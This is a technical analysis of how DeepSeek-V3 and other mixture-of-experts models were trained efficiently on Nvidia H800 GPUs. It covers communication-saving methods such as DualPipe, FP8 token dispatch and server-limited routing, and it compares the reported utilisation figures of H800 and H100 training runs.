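On an H800, the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3's narrow experts takes less time than moving their data. DeepSeek still trained the model at about 39% MFU by sending less data and by sending it while the GPUs did other work. Some of its methods compensate for the H800's slower NVLink, but most address the network between servers, which is no faster on a typical H100 cluster.

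### Spreading the model over 2,048 GPUs

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It has 61 layers and represents each token by 7,168 numbers. Each layer after the first three has 256 "routed" experts and one shared expert. A router picks eight of the routed experts for each token, while the shared expert processes every token.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used a 16-stage pipeline with 128 GPUs at each stage. It spread each layer's routed experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, four to a GPU. Most tokens therefore must cross the network to reach their experts.

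Memory limits make it hard to keep a layer's experts inside one server, whether it uses H800s or H100s. The routed experts hold about 654 billion of the model's parameters, which is 41 billion per pipeline stage, or 5.1 billion per GPU when split across eight GPUs. With two bytes for each parameter and four for its gradient, they would fill 31 GB of an 80 GB card, or 61 GB under DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, which keeps two copies of the model.

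### Avoiding tensor parallelism

DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism in training because, according to Zhao and colleagues, the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth makes the method inefficient.

A rough calculation supports them. The attention part of one DeepSeek-V3 layer has about 187 million parameters. Running a 4,096-token sequence forward through it takes about 2.2 trillion operations, counting only half the attention matrix. Split over eight GPUs at 65% of the BF16 peak, the arithmetic takes 0.43 ms. The two exchanges that tensor parallelism needs would move 103 MB per GPU, which takes 0.64 ms at the 160 GB/s an H800 achieves and 0.28 ms at the H100's 370 GB/s. Without overlap, the H800s would spend more time exchanging data than calculating. H100s would lose a lot of time as well. The real gap between the two chips may be smaller, because H100s fall well short of 370 GB/s on transfers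 of this size.

The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in his Interconnects article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, held that the slower 400 GB/s link is not restrictive for most ways of splitting a model, including eight-way tensor parallelism. That can be true for a wide dense model if transfers overlap very well with computation, but it is much harder to defend for DeepSeek-V3's attention, where the transfers take longer than the arithmetic.

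Training without tensor parallelism takes more GPU memory, because each GPU must hold all the attention parameters of its layers. To save memory elsewhere, DeepSeek recalculated some activations and stored others in FP8. It also kept the optimizer's running averages in BF16 instead of 32-bit precision and moved a smoothed copy of the parameters, used for monitoring, to the servers' ordinary memory.

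DeepSeek uses four-way tensor parallelism for attention when it runs the finished model for users, because splitting the work produces answers sooner. The H800's link is fast enough for tensor parallelism to work, but in training the method's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

### Eight network adapters per server

Each server has eight 400-gigabit network adapters, which Zhao and colleagues describe as compensation for the slower NVLink. Nvidia's own H100 servers have at least as many. The NVLink cut may have discouraged DeepSeek from economising on the network, but it did not lead DeepSeek to buy more adapters than an H100 customer normally would.

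DeepSeek wired the adapters together in a less standard way. The first adapter in each server connects only to the first adapters in the other servers, the second only to the second adapters, and so on, forming eight separate networks. This design can connect up to 16,384 GPUs with only two layers of switches. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it costs about $4,400 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. In their test, it trained DeepSeek-V3 as fast as a single network did, to within about 0.1%. However, data has to pass through a server to move from one network to another.

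### Sending each token to at most four servers

DeepSeek's router gives each token a score for every expert. An unrestricted router would simply choose the eight highest. DeepSeek limits the choice to four servers, each of which holds 32 of the layer's experts:

1. For each of the eight servers, the router adds up the token's two highest expert scores.
2. It keeps the four servers with the highest totals.
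3. It picks the eight best experts on those four servers.

Suppose a token is on the third GPU of its server and its eight experts sit in pairs on four other servers. DeepSeek's program sends four copies of the token over InfiniBand, one to the third GPU of each target server, so every copy stays on the same one of the eight networks. That GPU immediately forwards the token over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the two experts. Each server then adds its experts' results and sends back the sum. If one copy takes time *t* to cross the network, the outgoing trip takes 4*t*, instead of the 8*t* needed to send a separate copy to each expert.

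NVLink easily keeps up with InfiniBand. It achieves 160 GB/s, 3.2 times InfiniBand's 50 GB/s, so it can deliver 3.2 copies in the time one copy takes to arrive, and it needs to deliver only two. DeepSeek points out that each token could therefore use up to 13 experts (4 × 3.2) in the same communication time. With the H100's faster NVLink, the trip would still take 4*t*. The H800's NVLink would become the bottleneck only if DeepSeek tightened the limit to two servers, because NVLink would then need 2.5*t* to deliver all eight copies, while the network would need only 2*t*.

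The next table shows how much DeepSeek saved in the forward pass of one layer. Each GPU starts with 4,096 tokens. The times assume 40 GB/s per adapter, slightly less than Zhao and colleagues measured in tests on up to 128 GPUs.

| Method | Sent to experts (MB) | Sent back (MB) | Network time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per expert, BF16 | 470 | 470 | 23.5 |
| One copy per server, any number of servers, BF16 | 311 | 311 | 15.5 |
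| One copy per server, at most four servers, BF16 | 235 | 235 | 11.7 |
| The same, with outgoing tokens in FP8 | 117 | 235 | 8.8 |

(These figures count every chosen server as remote. If one in eight is the token's own, they all fall by an eighth.)

The second row assumes that the router picks experts at random, which spreads a token's eight experts across 5.3 servers on average. Sending one copy per server then saves 8 ms, about twice the additional saving from the four-server limit. The limit also prevents cases where a token's experts are on seven or eight servers.

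The four-server limit affects the model itself, because some tokens don't get the experts that the router scored highest. Zhao and colleagues say they tested the effect on accuracy with smaller models before the main run. They publish a figure for the accuracy lost to FP8, but none for the limit. DeepSeek removed the limit in its next major model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and redesigned how it splits the model to keep training efficient. This suggests that DeepSeek saw the limit as a concession to the hardware. The larger version of V4 uses six experts per token instead of eight. Each expert is 3,072 wide instead of 2,048, so the model does 50% more arithmetic for every byte it sends.

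### FP8 for outgoing tokens

DeepSeek-V3 sends tokens to their experts in FP8, which halves the outgoing traffic compared with BF16. Each group of 128 numbers shares a scaling factor, so one unusually large value reduces precision only within that group. The results come back in BF16 to preserve accuracy.

DeepSeek also tried to compress the data sent on the return trip, using an 8-bit format that stores logarithms. In tests on models with around 7 billion parameters, the format was more accurate than ordinary FP8. But encoding and decoding it could add 50% to 100% in overhead, so DeepSeek dropped it.

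DeepSeek's use of FP8 arithmetic, which is faster and saves memory, is unrelated to the link. Hopper's tensor cores, in the H100 as well as the H800, keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up FP8 products. DeepSeek therefore moves the partial sums to the chip's ordinary cores after every 128 products and finishes the addition there in 32 bits. In DeepSeek's tests on two smaller models, FP8 training kept the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) within 0.25% of a BF16 run.

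### DualPipe

Even after these savings, DeepSeek reports a ratio of computation to communication of about 1:1. The figures above give a similar result. Running 4,096 tokens forward through one MoE layer takes about 5.5 trillion operations, or 8.5 ms at 65% of the BF16 peak, while the network transfers take 8.8 ms. FP8 would shorten the computation and lower the ratio further. A GPU that alternated between computation and communication would be idle for about half of the forward pass.

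A single microbatch gives the GPU little to do during a transfer, since the experts need the tokens before they can start and the next layer needs the experts' results. DeepSeek's solution is a pipeline schedule called DualPipe. It pairs a microbatch on its forward pass with a different microbatch on its backward pass, so that one can use the tensor cores while the other uses the links. If A is the forward microbatch and B the backward one, a cycle goes roughly like this:

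1. The GPU sends A's tokens to their experts. Meanwhile, it takes B's gradients back through the experts it holds.
2. It returns B's gradients to the GPUs that the tokens came from. Meanwhile, it works out how B should change the experts' parameters, then runs A's tokens through the experts.
3. It sends A's results back. Meanwhile, it takes B's gradients back through attention.
4. It sends B's gradients to the experts of the previous layer. Meanwhile, it works out how B should change the attention parameters, then runs A through the attention of the next layer.

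The cycle then repeats with A one layer further on and B one layer further back. The transfers between pipeline stages also take place during this cycle. Computing the weight gradients can fill gaps in the schedule because no later step in the backward pass depends on them.

This works only if every GPU has a steady supply of both kinds of work, so DualPipe feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends at once. The GPUs at one end hold the first and last stages of the model, their neighbours hold the second and second-last, and so on. Each stage therefore exists in two places, and DualPipe needs two copies of the parameters. Because the experts are spread over 64 GPUs, the extra copy adds only about 1.7 billion parameters per GPU, or 3.4 GB at two bytes each, plus room for their gradients. Peak memory for activations also rises by a sixteenth.

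DualPipe also reduces the pipeline bubble. DeepSeek's report gives formulas for DualPipe and two older schedules, 1F1B and ZB1P. In the next table, *p* is the number of stages, *F* the time for a forward chunk, *B* the time for a full backward chunk, *W* the part of *B* spent on parameter gradients, and *FB* the time for an overlapped pair. The last two columns apply the formulas to 16 stages and count time in units of one chunk's forward arithmetic. The calculation assumes that the backward pass has twice the arithmetic of the forward pass and the same traffic, and that an overlapped pair hides all its communication.

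| Schedule | Bubble | No communication | Communication as long as forward arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B*) | 45 | 75 |
| ZB1P | (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B* − 2*W*) | 15 | 45 |
| DualPipe | (*p*/2 − 1)(*FB* + *B* − 3*W*) | 14 | 21 |

DeepSeek says that DualPipe has advantages even without heavy communication. It does improve on 1F1B in that case, but its gain over ZB1P is very small given that it needs a second copy of the parameters. With heavy communication, DualPipe halves ZB1P's bubble and also overlaps transfers with computation during the rest of the run.

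The overlap is incomplete in practice. Zhao and colleagues break down a 19.9-second training step. For 14.0 seconds, or 70% of the step, the GPUs pair forward and backward work, which hides communication. For another 3.6 seconds they have only forward or only backward work, so they can't hide communication this way. The bubble takes 2.1 seconds.

### The 20 processing units

DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), to communication. The tensor cores in these SMs, up to 15% of the chip's total, are almost entirely unused.

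Communication takes up SMs because the network adapter can't forward a token to another GPU over NVLink, so a program on the receiving GPU has to do it. DeepSeek divided the 20 SMs into ten channels. When tokens go out, separate groups of threads send them over InfiniBand, forward them from InfiniBand to NVLink, and receive them from NVLink. When results come back, the groups do these steps in reverse and add up results along the way. The program shifts threads between these jobs as the load changes. DeepSeek later released the communication code as an open-source library, DeepEP, and a rewritten version needs several times fewer SMs.

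Giving up 15% of the SMs is worthwhile if it hides most of the communication. If computation and communication each take one unit of time, alternating between them takes 2 units. Overlapping them, with computation on the remaining 112 SMs, takes 1.18 units, so throughput rises by 70%. If the 1:1 ratio holds only for the forward pass and the backward pass has twice as much arithmetic, the gain is 41%. Both gains are upper limits because they assume perfect overlap. The Next Platform imagined a much larger effect, in which GPUs that had been idle 75% of the time were kept busy, so that 2,048 of them did the work of 8,192. At DeepSeek's ratio, hiding all the communication could at most double throughput, even if it needed no SMs.

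Designing around the H800 also took engineering time, which is hard to measure. Lambert counts 139 technical authors on the DeepSeek-V3 report and estimates that only three to five other AI laboratories had done this kind of optimisation well. The 139 worked on the whole model, and no source gives a separate figure for the work on communication.

### Do these choices make sense only on H800s?

In January 2025 Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". His main evidence was DeepSeek's use of the 20 SMs. He wrote that programming them this way is impossible in CUDA, Nvidia's usual programming platform, so DeepSeek's engineers had to use PTX, a low-level instruction set for Nvidia's chips. He thought that with H100s DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimisations.

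Thompson writes "memory bandwidth" when he means the bandwidth between chips, a common mistake. He also gives PTX a larger role than DeepSeek does. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its custom PTX instructions reduce the communication code's use of the chip's shared cache, so that the code interferes less with the SMs doing arithmetic.

The argument's larger problem is that most of these methods manage InfiniBand traffic, which is just as fast on an H100 cluster with the same adapters. The table sorts the methods by whether an H100 owner training the same model would want them.

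| Choice | Main problem | Due to the NVLink cut? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism | Slow exchanges inside a server | Largely, though H100s would also lose time | More memory per GPU, some recalculation |
| Eight 400-gigabit adapters | Network speed | DeepSeek says partly, but H100 servers have them too | Equipment |
| One copy per server, forwarded over NVLink | Network speed | No | SMs |
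| At most four servers per token | Network speed | No | Restricted choice of experts |
| Outgoing tokens in FP8 | Network speed | No | Some precision |
| FP8 arithmetic | Cost of arithmetic, memory | No | Rescaling, extra additions |
| DualPipe | Network speed, pipeline bubble | No | Second copy of the parameters |
| 20 SMs for communication | Moving data between network and NVLink | No | 15% of the chip's SMs |

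A faster NVLink would, if anything, make forwarding more attractive, because a server could pass copies of a token to more of its experts in the same time. It might also let DeepSeek move the same data with fewer SMs, but DeepSeek would still forward it.

Other researchers treat the methods as general. *Introducing Piper* (2026), a University of Washington paper on a system for programming training schedules, attributes DeepSeek's 1:1 ratio of computation to communication to slow links between servers, and uses a variant of DualPipe as an example of a good schedule. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese-language survey, describes DualPipe and limits on how many servers a token can reach as responses to a wider trend towards using smaller experts and sending each token to more of them. In V4, DeepSeek kept FP8 for outgoing tokens and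 used an adjusted version of DualPipe.

Thompson's point about a larger cluster is more convincing. A laboratory that can buy more GPUs may well prefer that to spending months on communication code. DeepSeek had designed its network for up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues say that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000. A shortage of GPUs is a good reason to get more out of each one, regardless of NVLink speed.

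## Software that hides or reduces traffic on H800 servers

An H800 owner with a different model can't simply copy DeepSeek's design, but other software can also reduce the time lost to communication. When ByteDance trained one of its internal MoE models on Hopper GPUs, Jin and colleagues found that communication took 43.6% of the forward pass and 32% of the whole training time. Removing all of it would have made training at most 1.47 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.68). An owner can get part of that gain by sending less data, sending it while the GPUs calculate, or moving some of it to otherwise idle links.

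### Sending less

ByteDance's training system, MegaScale-MoE, reduces traffic mainly by replacing tensor parallelism inside the server with sequence parallelism for attention and expert parallelism for the experts. The table applies the earlier traffic formulas to the forward pass of one layer in ByteDance's 352-billion-parameter model, which has a hidden size of 4,096 and sends each token to three experts. Eight GPUs process one 8,192-token sequence in BF16.

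| Part of the layer | Tensor parallelism (MB sent per GPU) | MegaScale-MoE (MB sent per GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 117 | 37 |
| Experts | 117 | 44 |

The total falls from 235 MB to 81 MB, which cuts the transfer time at the H800's nominal 200 GB/s from 1.2 ms to 0.4 ms. An H100 server still using tensor parallelism would need 0.5 ms at 450 GB/s. For this model, splitting the work differently saves slightly more time than the H100's faster NVLink would.

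The figure for experts applies when GPUs send each token only to its chosen experts. Every GPU then has to exchange data with every other, which is less efficient per byte than passing data around a ring. In a test with Mixtral-8×7B, sending all tokens to all GPUs was faster once each token used more than six experts.

Jin and colleagues tested the new split on one server with eight H800 SXM modules, using shortened versions of six MoE models and turning off their other optimisations. MFU was 14.9–32.9% higher than with tensor parallelism. Some of this gain comes from keeping the experts' matrices whole rather than from lighter traffic. The extra copies of the attention parameters raised total memory use by only 1.2–5.4%, because experts take up most of the memory in a large MoE model.

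MegaScale-MoE also compresses gradients. Programs usually send them in 32 bits, because rounding errors build up when GPUs add numbers in BF16 at every step around a ring. MegaScale-MoE rounds each GPU's finished gradients to BF16 once, sends them directly to the GPU responsible for that part of the model, and adds them there in 32 bits. This halves the gradient traffic. A 7-billion-parameter MoE model learned almost equally well with and without the compression. Most of this traffic crosses the network between servers, so an H100 owner would benefit just as much.

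Unlike rounding, *ZipCCL* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compresses the traffic without losing any information. Eight of a BF16 number's 16 bits hold its exponent, which sets its rough size. The values that GPUs exchange in training approximately follow a bell curve, and seven exponents cover about 97% of them. ZipCCL replaces those seven with three-bit codes and stores the rarer exponents separately, which cuts most numbers from 16 bits to 11. It calculates the common exponents from the standard deviation of the data because counting them would take too long.

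On 16 H800s, ZipCCL made training 1.13 times as fast for both a Qwen3 MoE model and the dense Llama 3 8B. These tests probably overstate its benefit, because each GPU processed one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, far below the several thousand tokens per GPU that data parallelism needs to hide its traffic.

### Hiding the transfers

MegaScale-MoE hides much of its remaining traffic by reordering steps that don't depend on each other. For example, to save memory, it recomputes activations in the backward pass while other data is in transit. For two Mixtral models on 128 H800s, this reduced activation memory by 45.5% and 57.2% and changed training speed by less than 0.5%. DeepSeek's DualPipe, by contrast, needs a second copy of the parameters.

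Reordering doesn't help when the next step needs the very data that is in transit, as often happens in the forward pass. For these steps, MegaScale-MoE uses the fact that a GPU already computes a large matrix multiplication in small blocks called tiles:

1. The GPU starts on tiles that need only the data it already holds. Meanwhile, data arrives from the other GPUs.
2. When a piece arrives, a signal in the GPU's memory releases the tiles that were waiting for it.
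3. In steps that end with a transfer, each finished tile leaves for its destination while the GPU computes the rest.

For mixture-of-experts layers, the program also sorts tokens by the GPU they came from, so that most tiles wait for data from only one or a few GPUs. Tile-by-tile overlap cut the time per training iteration by 7.1–12.9%.

*FLUX*, an earlier ByteDance paper, applies the same idea to dense models with tensor parallelism. Its software combines the transfers and the multiplication in a single GPU program, or "kernel", instead of splitting the multiplication into smaller ones. Chang and colleagues measure the share of communication time each method saves. Perfect overlap scores 100%, no overlap scores zero, and a method that slows things down scores below zero. In their tests of individual operations on H800s, FLUX averaged 72%, while Nvidia's TransformerEngine library, which uses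 the older splitting method, averaged 20%.

The gain for a whole training run is much smaller, because communication takes up only part of the time. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-3 175B and Llama-2 70B on 128 GPUs with eight-way tensor parallelism. On H800s, FLUX was up to 1.10 times as fast as Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training framework, run without overlap, and up to 1.05 times as fast as TransformerEngine. On A100s with NVLink, it was up to 1.05 and 1.04 times as fast, respectively. Exposed communication took only about 8–11% of the A100s' time without FLUX, so there was little time to save.

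DeepSeek has since taken a similar approach. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a single kernel that sends tokens to their experts, runs the experts and returns the results. It processes the experts in small groups to keep both the links and the tensor cores busy. DeepSeek designed the kernel partly to need less link bandwidth, and released the code as MegaMoE. How much traffic it can hide still depends on the ratio of arithmetic to traffic, as with Jin and colleagues' *R*.

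Hidden communication usually occupies some of the GPU's SMs, as it did in DeepSeek's training. Fei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 32 H800s in *HOCCL*. Pipeline and data-parallel transfers took up an average of 11.2 of each chip's 132 SMs while a 6.7-billion-parameter dense model trained. When transfers occupied about a tenth of the SMs, the forward pass slowed by 8.5% and the backward pass by 7.7%.

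Their software, HOCCL, runs these transfers on the GPU's copy engines, which move data without using SMs. A copy engine takes about five times as long to start a transfer, so HOCCL splits the data into chunks and keeps several in motion at once. Compared with NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication library, HOCCL raised training throughput by 2.4% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 5.1% for a 32-billion-parameter one. HOCCL can't take over operations that add numbers during a transfer, such as summing gradients, so those still use SMs.

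Fei and colleagues also measured NVLink speed between two H800s. With 1 GB transfers, the copy engines reached 192 GB/s in one direction, close to the nominal 200. NCCL reached 156 GB/s with eight SMs, about the same as the 160 GB/s that Zhao and colleagues treat as achievable. Some of the gap between nominal and achieved speed is therefore due to software. NCCL was faster on small transfers, reaching 41 GB/s at 2 MB, compared with only about 20 GB/s for HOCCL.

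### Using idle links

GPUs in the same server can also exchange data over PCIe and through their network adapters, but both paths are normally idle while NVLink is busy. *FlexLink* (Shen, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) describes software, built at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, that uses all three paths at once.

An exchange finishes only when its slowest part does, so sending too much over PCIe would make the whole exchange slower. FlexLink finds a good split by trial:

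1. When a job starts, FlexLink gives NVLink most of the data and times each path. This tuning takes about ten seconds.
2. If PCIe or the adapter finishes last, FlexLink moves some of that path's share to NVLink. If NVLink finishes last, it moves some of NVLink's share to the fastest other path.
3. Whenever a different path becomes the slowest, FlexLink halves the amount it moves, so the split settles down instead of swinging back and forth.
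4. During the job, it checks the timings of roughly the last ten exchanges and makes a small correction if one path is consistently late.

Shen and colleagues compared FlexLink with NCCL on an eight-GPU H800 server. The table shows how much it increased bandwidth for 256 MB messages.

| GPUs taking part | All-reduce | All-gather |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 22% |
| 4 | 20% | 27% |
| 8 | 2% | 24% |

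FlexLink moved between 2% and 22% of the data from NVLink to PCIe and the network adapters. It gained almost nothing for an all-reduce over eight GPUs, which takes 14 sequential steps, compared with seven for an all-gather. PCIe and the network adapters add a delay at every step, so FlexLink left nearly all the data for that all-reduce on NVLink.

The gains would be smaller on an H100. PCIe carries 128 GB/s on either chip, counting both directions, which is 32% of the H800's NVLink bandwidth but only 14% of the H100's. The adapter doesn't raise this limit, because its traffic reaches the GPU through the same PCIe connection. Even perfect use of the idle links could therefore add at most 14% on an H100, about half of FlexLink's best result in H800 tests.

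Shen and colleagues did not test FlexLink in training, and FlexLink does not support the all-to-all exchanges that expert parallelism normally uses. The tensor-parallel layer calculated earlier gives an estimate of its effect on a dense model. If all-gathers ran 24% faster and communication did not overlap with computation, the H800's forward pass would take about 5% less time. The gain would probably be smaller in a run over many servers, where the adapters and PCIe connections already carry traffic between them.

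Uneven traffic between servers can leave some network links idle. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *RailWave* that tokens leaving a server for their experts can crowd onto a few of its adapters, and that several servers often send to the same server at once. RailWave first uses the fast links inside each server to spread the tokens evenly over its adapters. It then arranges the transfers in rounds so that each server receives from only one other at a time.

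Wang and colleagues replayed traffic based on the training of a 106-billion-parameter MoE model on 32 H800s. With RailWave, communication was 2.02 to 5.84 times as fast as with DeepSeek's DeepEP library alone. They chose the sending patterns, including an extreme case with heavy collisions, and timed only the communication, so the effect on a whole training run is unknown. RailWave also sped up communication on H20s, by up to 4.36 times. H100 clusters can have the same problem.

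### Nearly twice the speed on the same chips

Jin and colleagues also compared the full MegaScale-MoE system with Megatron-LM by training the 352-billion-parameter model on up to 1,440 H800s, with the same batch size for both systems.

| H800s | Megatron-LM: days per trillion tokens | MegaScale-MoE: days per trillion tokens | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 76.6 | 42.4 | 1.81× |
| 480 | 38.4 | 23.2 | 1.65× |
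| 720 | 26.9 | 15.6 | 1.72× |
| 960 | 21.2 | 12.0 | 1.77× |
| 1,440 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 1.88× |

With the better software, 720 H800s did almost exactly the work of 1,440.

Not all of MegaScale-MoE's speed-up over Megatron-LM comes from hiding or reducing traffic. In ByteDance's internal model, removing communication entirely would have given a speed-up of at most 1.47 times. Megatron-LM may have spent more of its time on communication than that model did, but MegaScale-MoE also multiplies larger matrices and has faster code for rearranging tokens in memory.

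The baseline was also weak, with Megatron-LM reaching only about 15% MFU on 1,440 GPUs. Jin and colleagues say they chose the best configuration for each system, but they used a months-old version of Megatron-LM and ran it with tensor parallelism inside each server, which works poorly for MoE models. An H800 owner who starts from current software should see a smaller gain.

Nvidia has since built similar remedies into its own framework, Megatron Core, which supports DeepEP and overlaps expert traffic with computation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia's report on the framework, recommends expert parallelism over splitting each expert across GPUs. Without such measures, according to the report, expert traffic can take up to 60% of training time in models like DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia tests the framework on H100s and newer GB200s, neither of which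 has the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth.

ByteDance's results on other chips also suggest that most of the gain isn't specific to the H800. Jin and colleagues trained Mixtral-8×7B on 32 H800s, 32 A100s and 32 H20s, but did not test H100s. MegaScale-MoE beat Megatron-LM by up to 1.58 times and was ahead on all three chips, including the H20, which has the full 900 GB/s of NVLink. FlexLink is the clearest exception, because its potential depends on how slow NVLink is compared with PCIe.

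The choice of software can therefore matter more than the choice between the two chips. In the tensor-parallel example, the slower link added at most 33% to the H800's time over both passes, while older software added 65–88% to the time ByteDance's model needed on identical H800s. A lab with H800s and good software could well train such a model faster than a lab with the same number of H100s and poor software.

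## Comparing measured utilisation on H800s and H100s

Published MFU figures provide most of the evidence for comparing H800s with H100s, but the comparison is imprecise because software can affect MFU more than the choice of chip does. Laboratories also calculate MFU in different ways, so their figures need converting to a common basis before they are compared.

### Reported figures

Utilisation figures have been published for three large runs on H800s, all of MoE models. DeepSeek-V3 reached 43.7% when the full attention matrix is counted and 38.9% when half of it is. Jin and colleagues report 32.5% for ByteDance's 352-billion-parameter model on 240 H800s, falling to 27.9% on 1,440.

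The third is ERNIE 4.5, a family of models from the Chinese search company Baidu. TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025) gives an MFU of "up to 47%" without naming the chip. It was probably the H800, since *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B Pre-Training*, Baidu's instructions for reproducing the training of its 300-billion-parameter language model, specifies at least 96 H800s. The instructions also include a script for 2,016 GPUs.

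The best-documented large run on H100s is older and trained a dense model. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives utilisation of 42.4% on 1,536 GPUs and 41.0% on 6,144. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3 405B, another dense model from 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s.

More recent figures for H100 utilisation vary widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, reports 56% on 128 GPUs. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes Turkish legal models, reports medians of about 19% to 21% on up to 400 GPUs. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives speeds for two MoE models, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Dividing these speeds by 989 TFLOP/s gives 37.2% and 32.4%.

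The last column of the table puts the runs on the same basis as far as possible by counting half the attention matrix, leaving out recomputation and dividing by the BF16 peak.

| Run | Model | GPUs | Number format | Reported MFU | Attention counted | MFU on one basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | MoE, 671B | 2,048 H800s | Much in FP8 | 43.7% or 38.9% | Full or half | 38.9% |
| MegaScale-MoE | MoE, 352B | 240 to 1,440 H800s | BF16 | 32.5% to 27.9% | Half (inferred) | 32.5% to 27.9% |
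| ERNIE 4.5 | MoE, 300B | Probably 2,016 H800s | Much in FP8 | Up to 47% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Dense | 1,536 to 6,144 H100s | BF16 | 42.4% to 41.0% | Full (inferred) | 41.5% to 40.1% |
| Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 test | MoE, 685B | 1,024 H100s | Much in FP8 | 37.2% | Half (inferred) | 35.7% |
| Nvidia's Qwen3 test | MoE, 235B | 256 H100s | BF16 | 32.4% | Half (inferred) | 32.4% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Dense, 6.9B | 128 H100s | BF16 | 56% | Unclear | About 41% |
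| *Mecellem Models* | Dense, 1.7B and 4B | Up to 400 H100s | BF16 | 20.7% to 18.7% | Unclear | About 20% |

(Nvidia's 685 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3 include an extra module that predicts one more token. DeepSeek's 671 billion do not.)

### Converting to one basis

Readers can often use a training run's MFU and its speed in tokens per second to work out how its operations were counted. The Nemotron-4 training run processed 768 sequences of 4,096 tokens in 10.3 seconds on 1,536 GPUs, or about 199 tokens per second per GPU. At an MFU of 42.4%, this implies 2.11 trillion operations per token.

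*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a standard formula for this number:

operations per token = 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × model width × sequence length

The second term covers the whole attention matrix. For Nemotron-4 the formula gives 2.105 trillion, which matches, whereas counting half the matrix would give 2.06 trillion.

The same check on ByteDance's model gives 282 billion operations per token, which fits a count of half the matrix. (This assumes one shared expert per layer, which the model's total of 352 billion parameters also implies.)

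Counting half the attention matrix instead of all of it lowers Nemotron-4's MFU by 2%, ByteDance's by 4% and DeepSeek-V3's by 11%. The drop is largest for DeepSeek-V3 because it does an unusually large share of its arithmetic in attention. Recent papers often state how they count operations. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), on training with Huawei's Ascend chips, counts half the matrix and only the experts each token uses. *ForgeTrain* (2026) adds up every operation in the model instead of using a formula.

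Recomputation can inflate reported utilisation by a third. A program that saves memory by rerunning the whole forward pass does eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. MFU should leave out the extra two, but software logs sometimes include them. This probably explains the 56% in *Deep Ignorance*. Each of its models has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens in 15,632 GPU-hours. At six operations per parameter per token, that works out to 405 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 41% of the peak. At eight, it is 540 TFLOP/s, close to the 558 that the paper reports.

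The denominator leaves even more room for error. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) shows where the server H100's peak comes from:

132 processing blocks × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second ≈ 989 TFLOP/s

The H100's maximum clock speed is 1.98 GHz, but its tensor cores run at no more than 1.83 GHz for 16-bit and 8-bit operations. Calculating peak 16-bit throughput from the higher clock would give 1,070 teraFLOP/s and make every MFU about 8% lower.

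| If the reported figure | Multiply it by |
|---|---|
| Divides by the FP8 peak | 2 |
| Divides by a peak with sparsity | 2 |
| Divides a server chip's speed by the PCIe card's peak of 756 | 0.76 |
| Divides by an "achievable" peak of 794.5 | 0.80 |
| Counts a full recomputation of the forward pass | 0.75 |
| Counts the full attention matrix | 0.89 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.98 for Nemotron-4 |

(The 794.5 TFLOP/s is an estimate of what H100s reach in real matrix multiplications. *Deep Ignorance* uses it for a second figure, 70%.)

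DeepSeek ran much of the arithmetic in FP8 but not all of it, so a fair utilisation figure for its run lies somewhere between 19.5% (dividing by the FP8 peak) and 38.9% (dividing by the BF16 peak). The BF16 figure works well enough for estimating how long a run takes, provided that the estimate also uses the BF16 peak.

Measured utilisation also depends on the period covered. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a run on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, reports 21% utilisation during steady running but 18% including the slow periods after restarts. DeepSeek's figure seems to hold outside the test. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says training took 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, or 1,543 tokens per second per GPU, and the test run processed 1,542.

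### Why the table can't give the H800's penalty

Taken at face value, the figures in the last column suggest that the H800's slower link does not reduce utilisation. ByteDance reached 32.5% on 240 H800s, and Nvidia reached 32.4% for Qwen3 on 256 H100s. Both used the same number format and counted attention the same way.

But ByteDance's model depends much less on link bandwidth than Qwen3 does. Its experts are 14,336 wide, so the GPUs do a lot of arithmetic for each byte they send. Nvidia chose Qwen3 as a benchmark partly because its many small experts make communication heavy and matrix multiplication inefficient. Since the H800 matched the H100's utilisation while running an easier model, the comparison doesn't show how much the H800's lower link bandwidth reduces utilisation.

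Utilisation in the H100 runs ranges from about 19% to 41% on the common basis, a wider spread than any plausible effect of NVLink. *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* reports MFU from 32% to 51% for a single model in the 16-GPU tests mentioned earlier, depending on how the model was split across GPUs and how long the sequences were.

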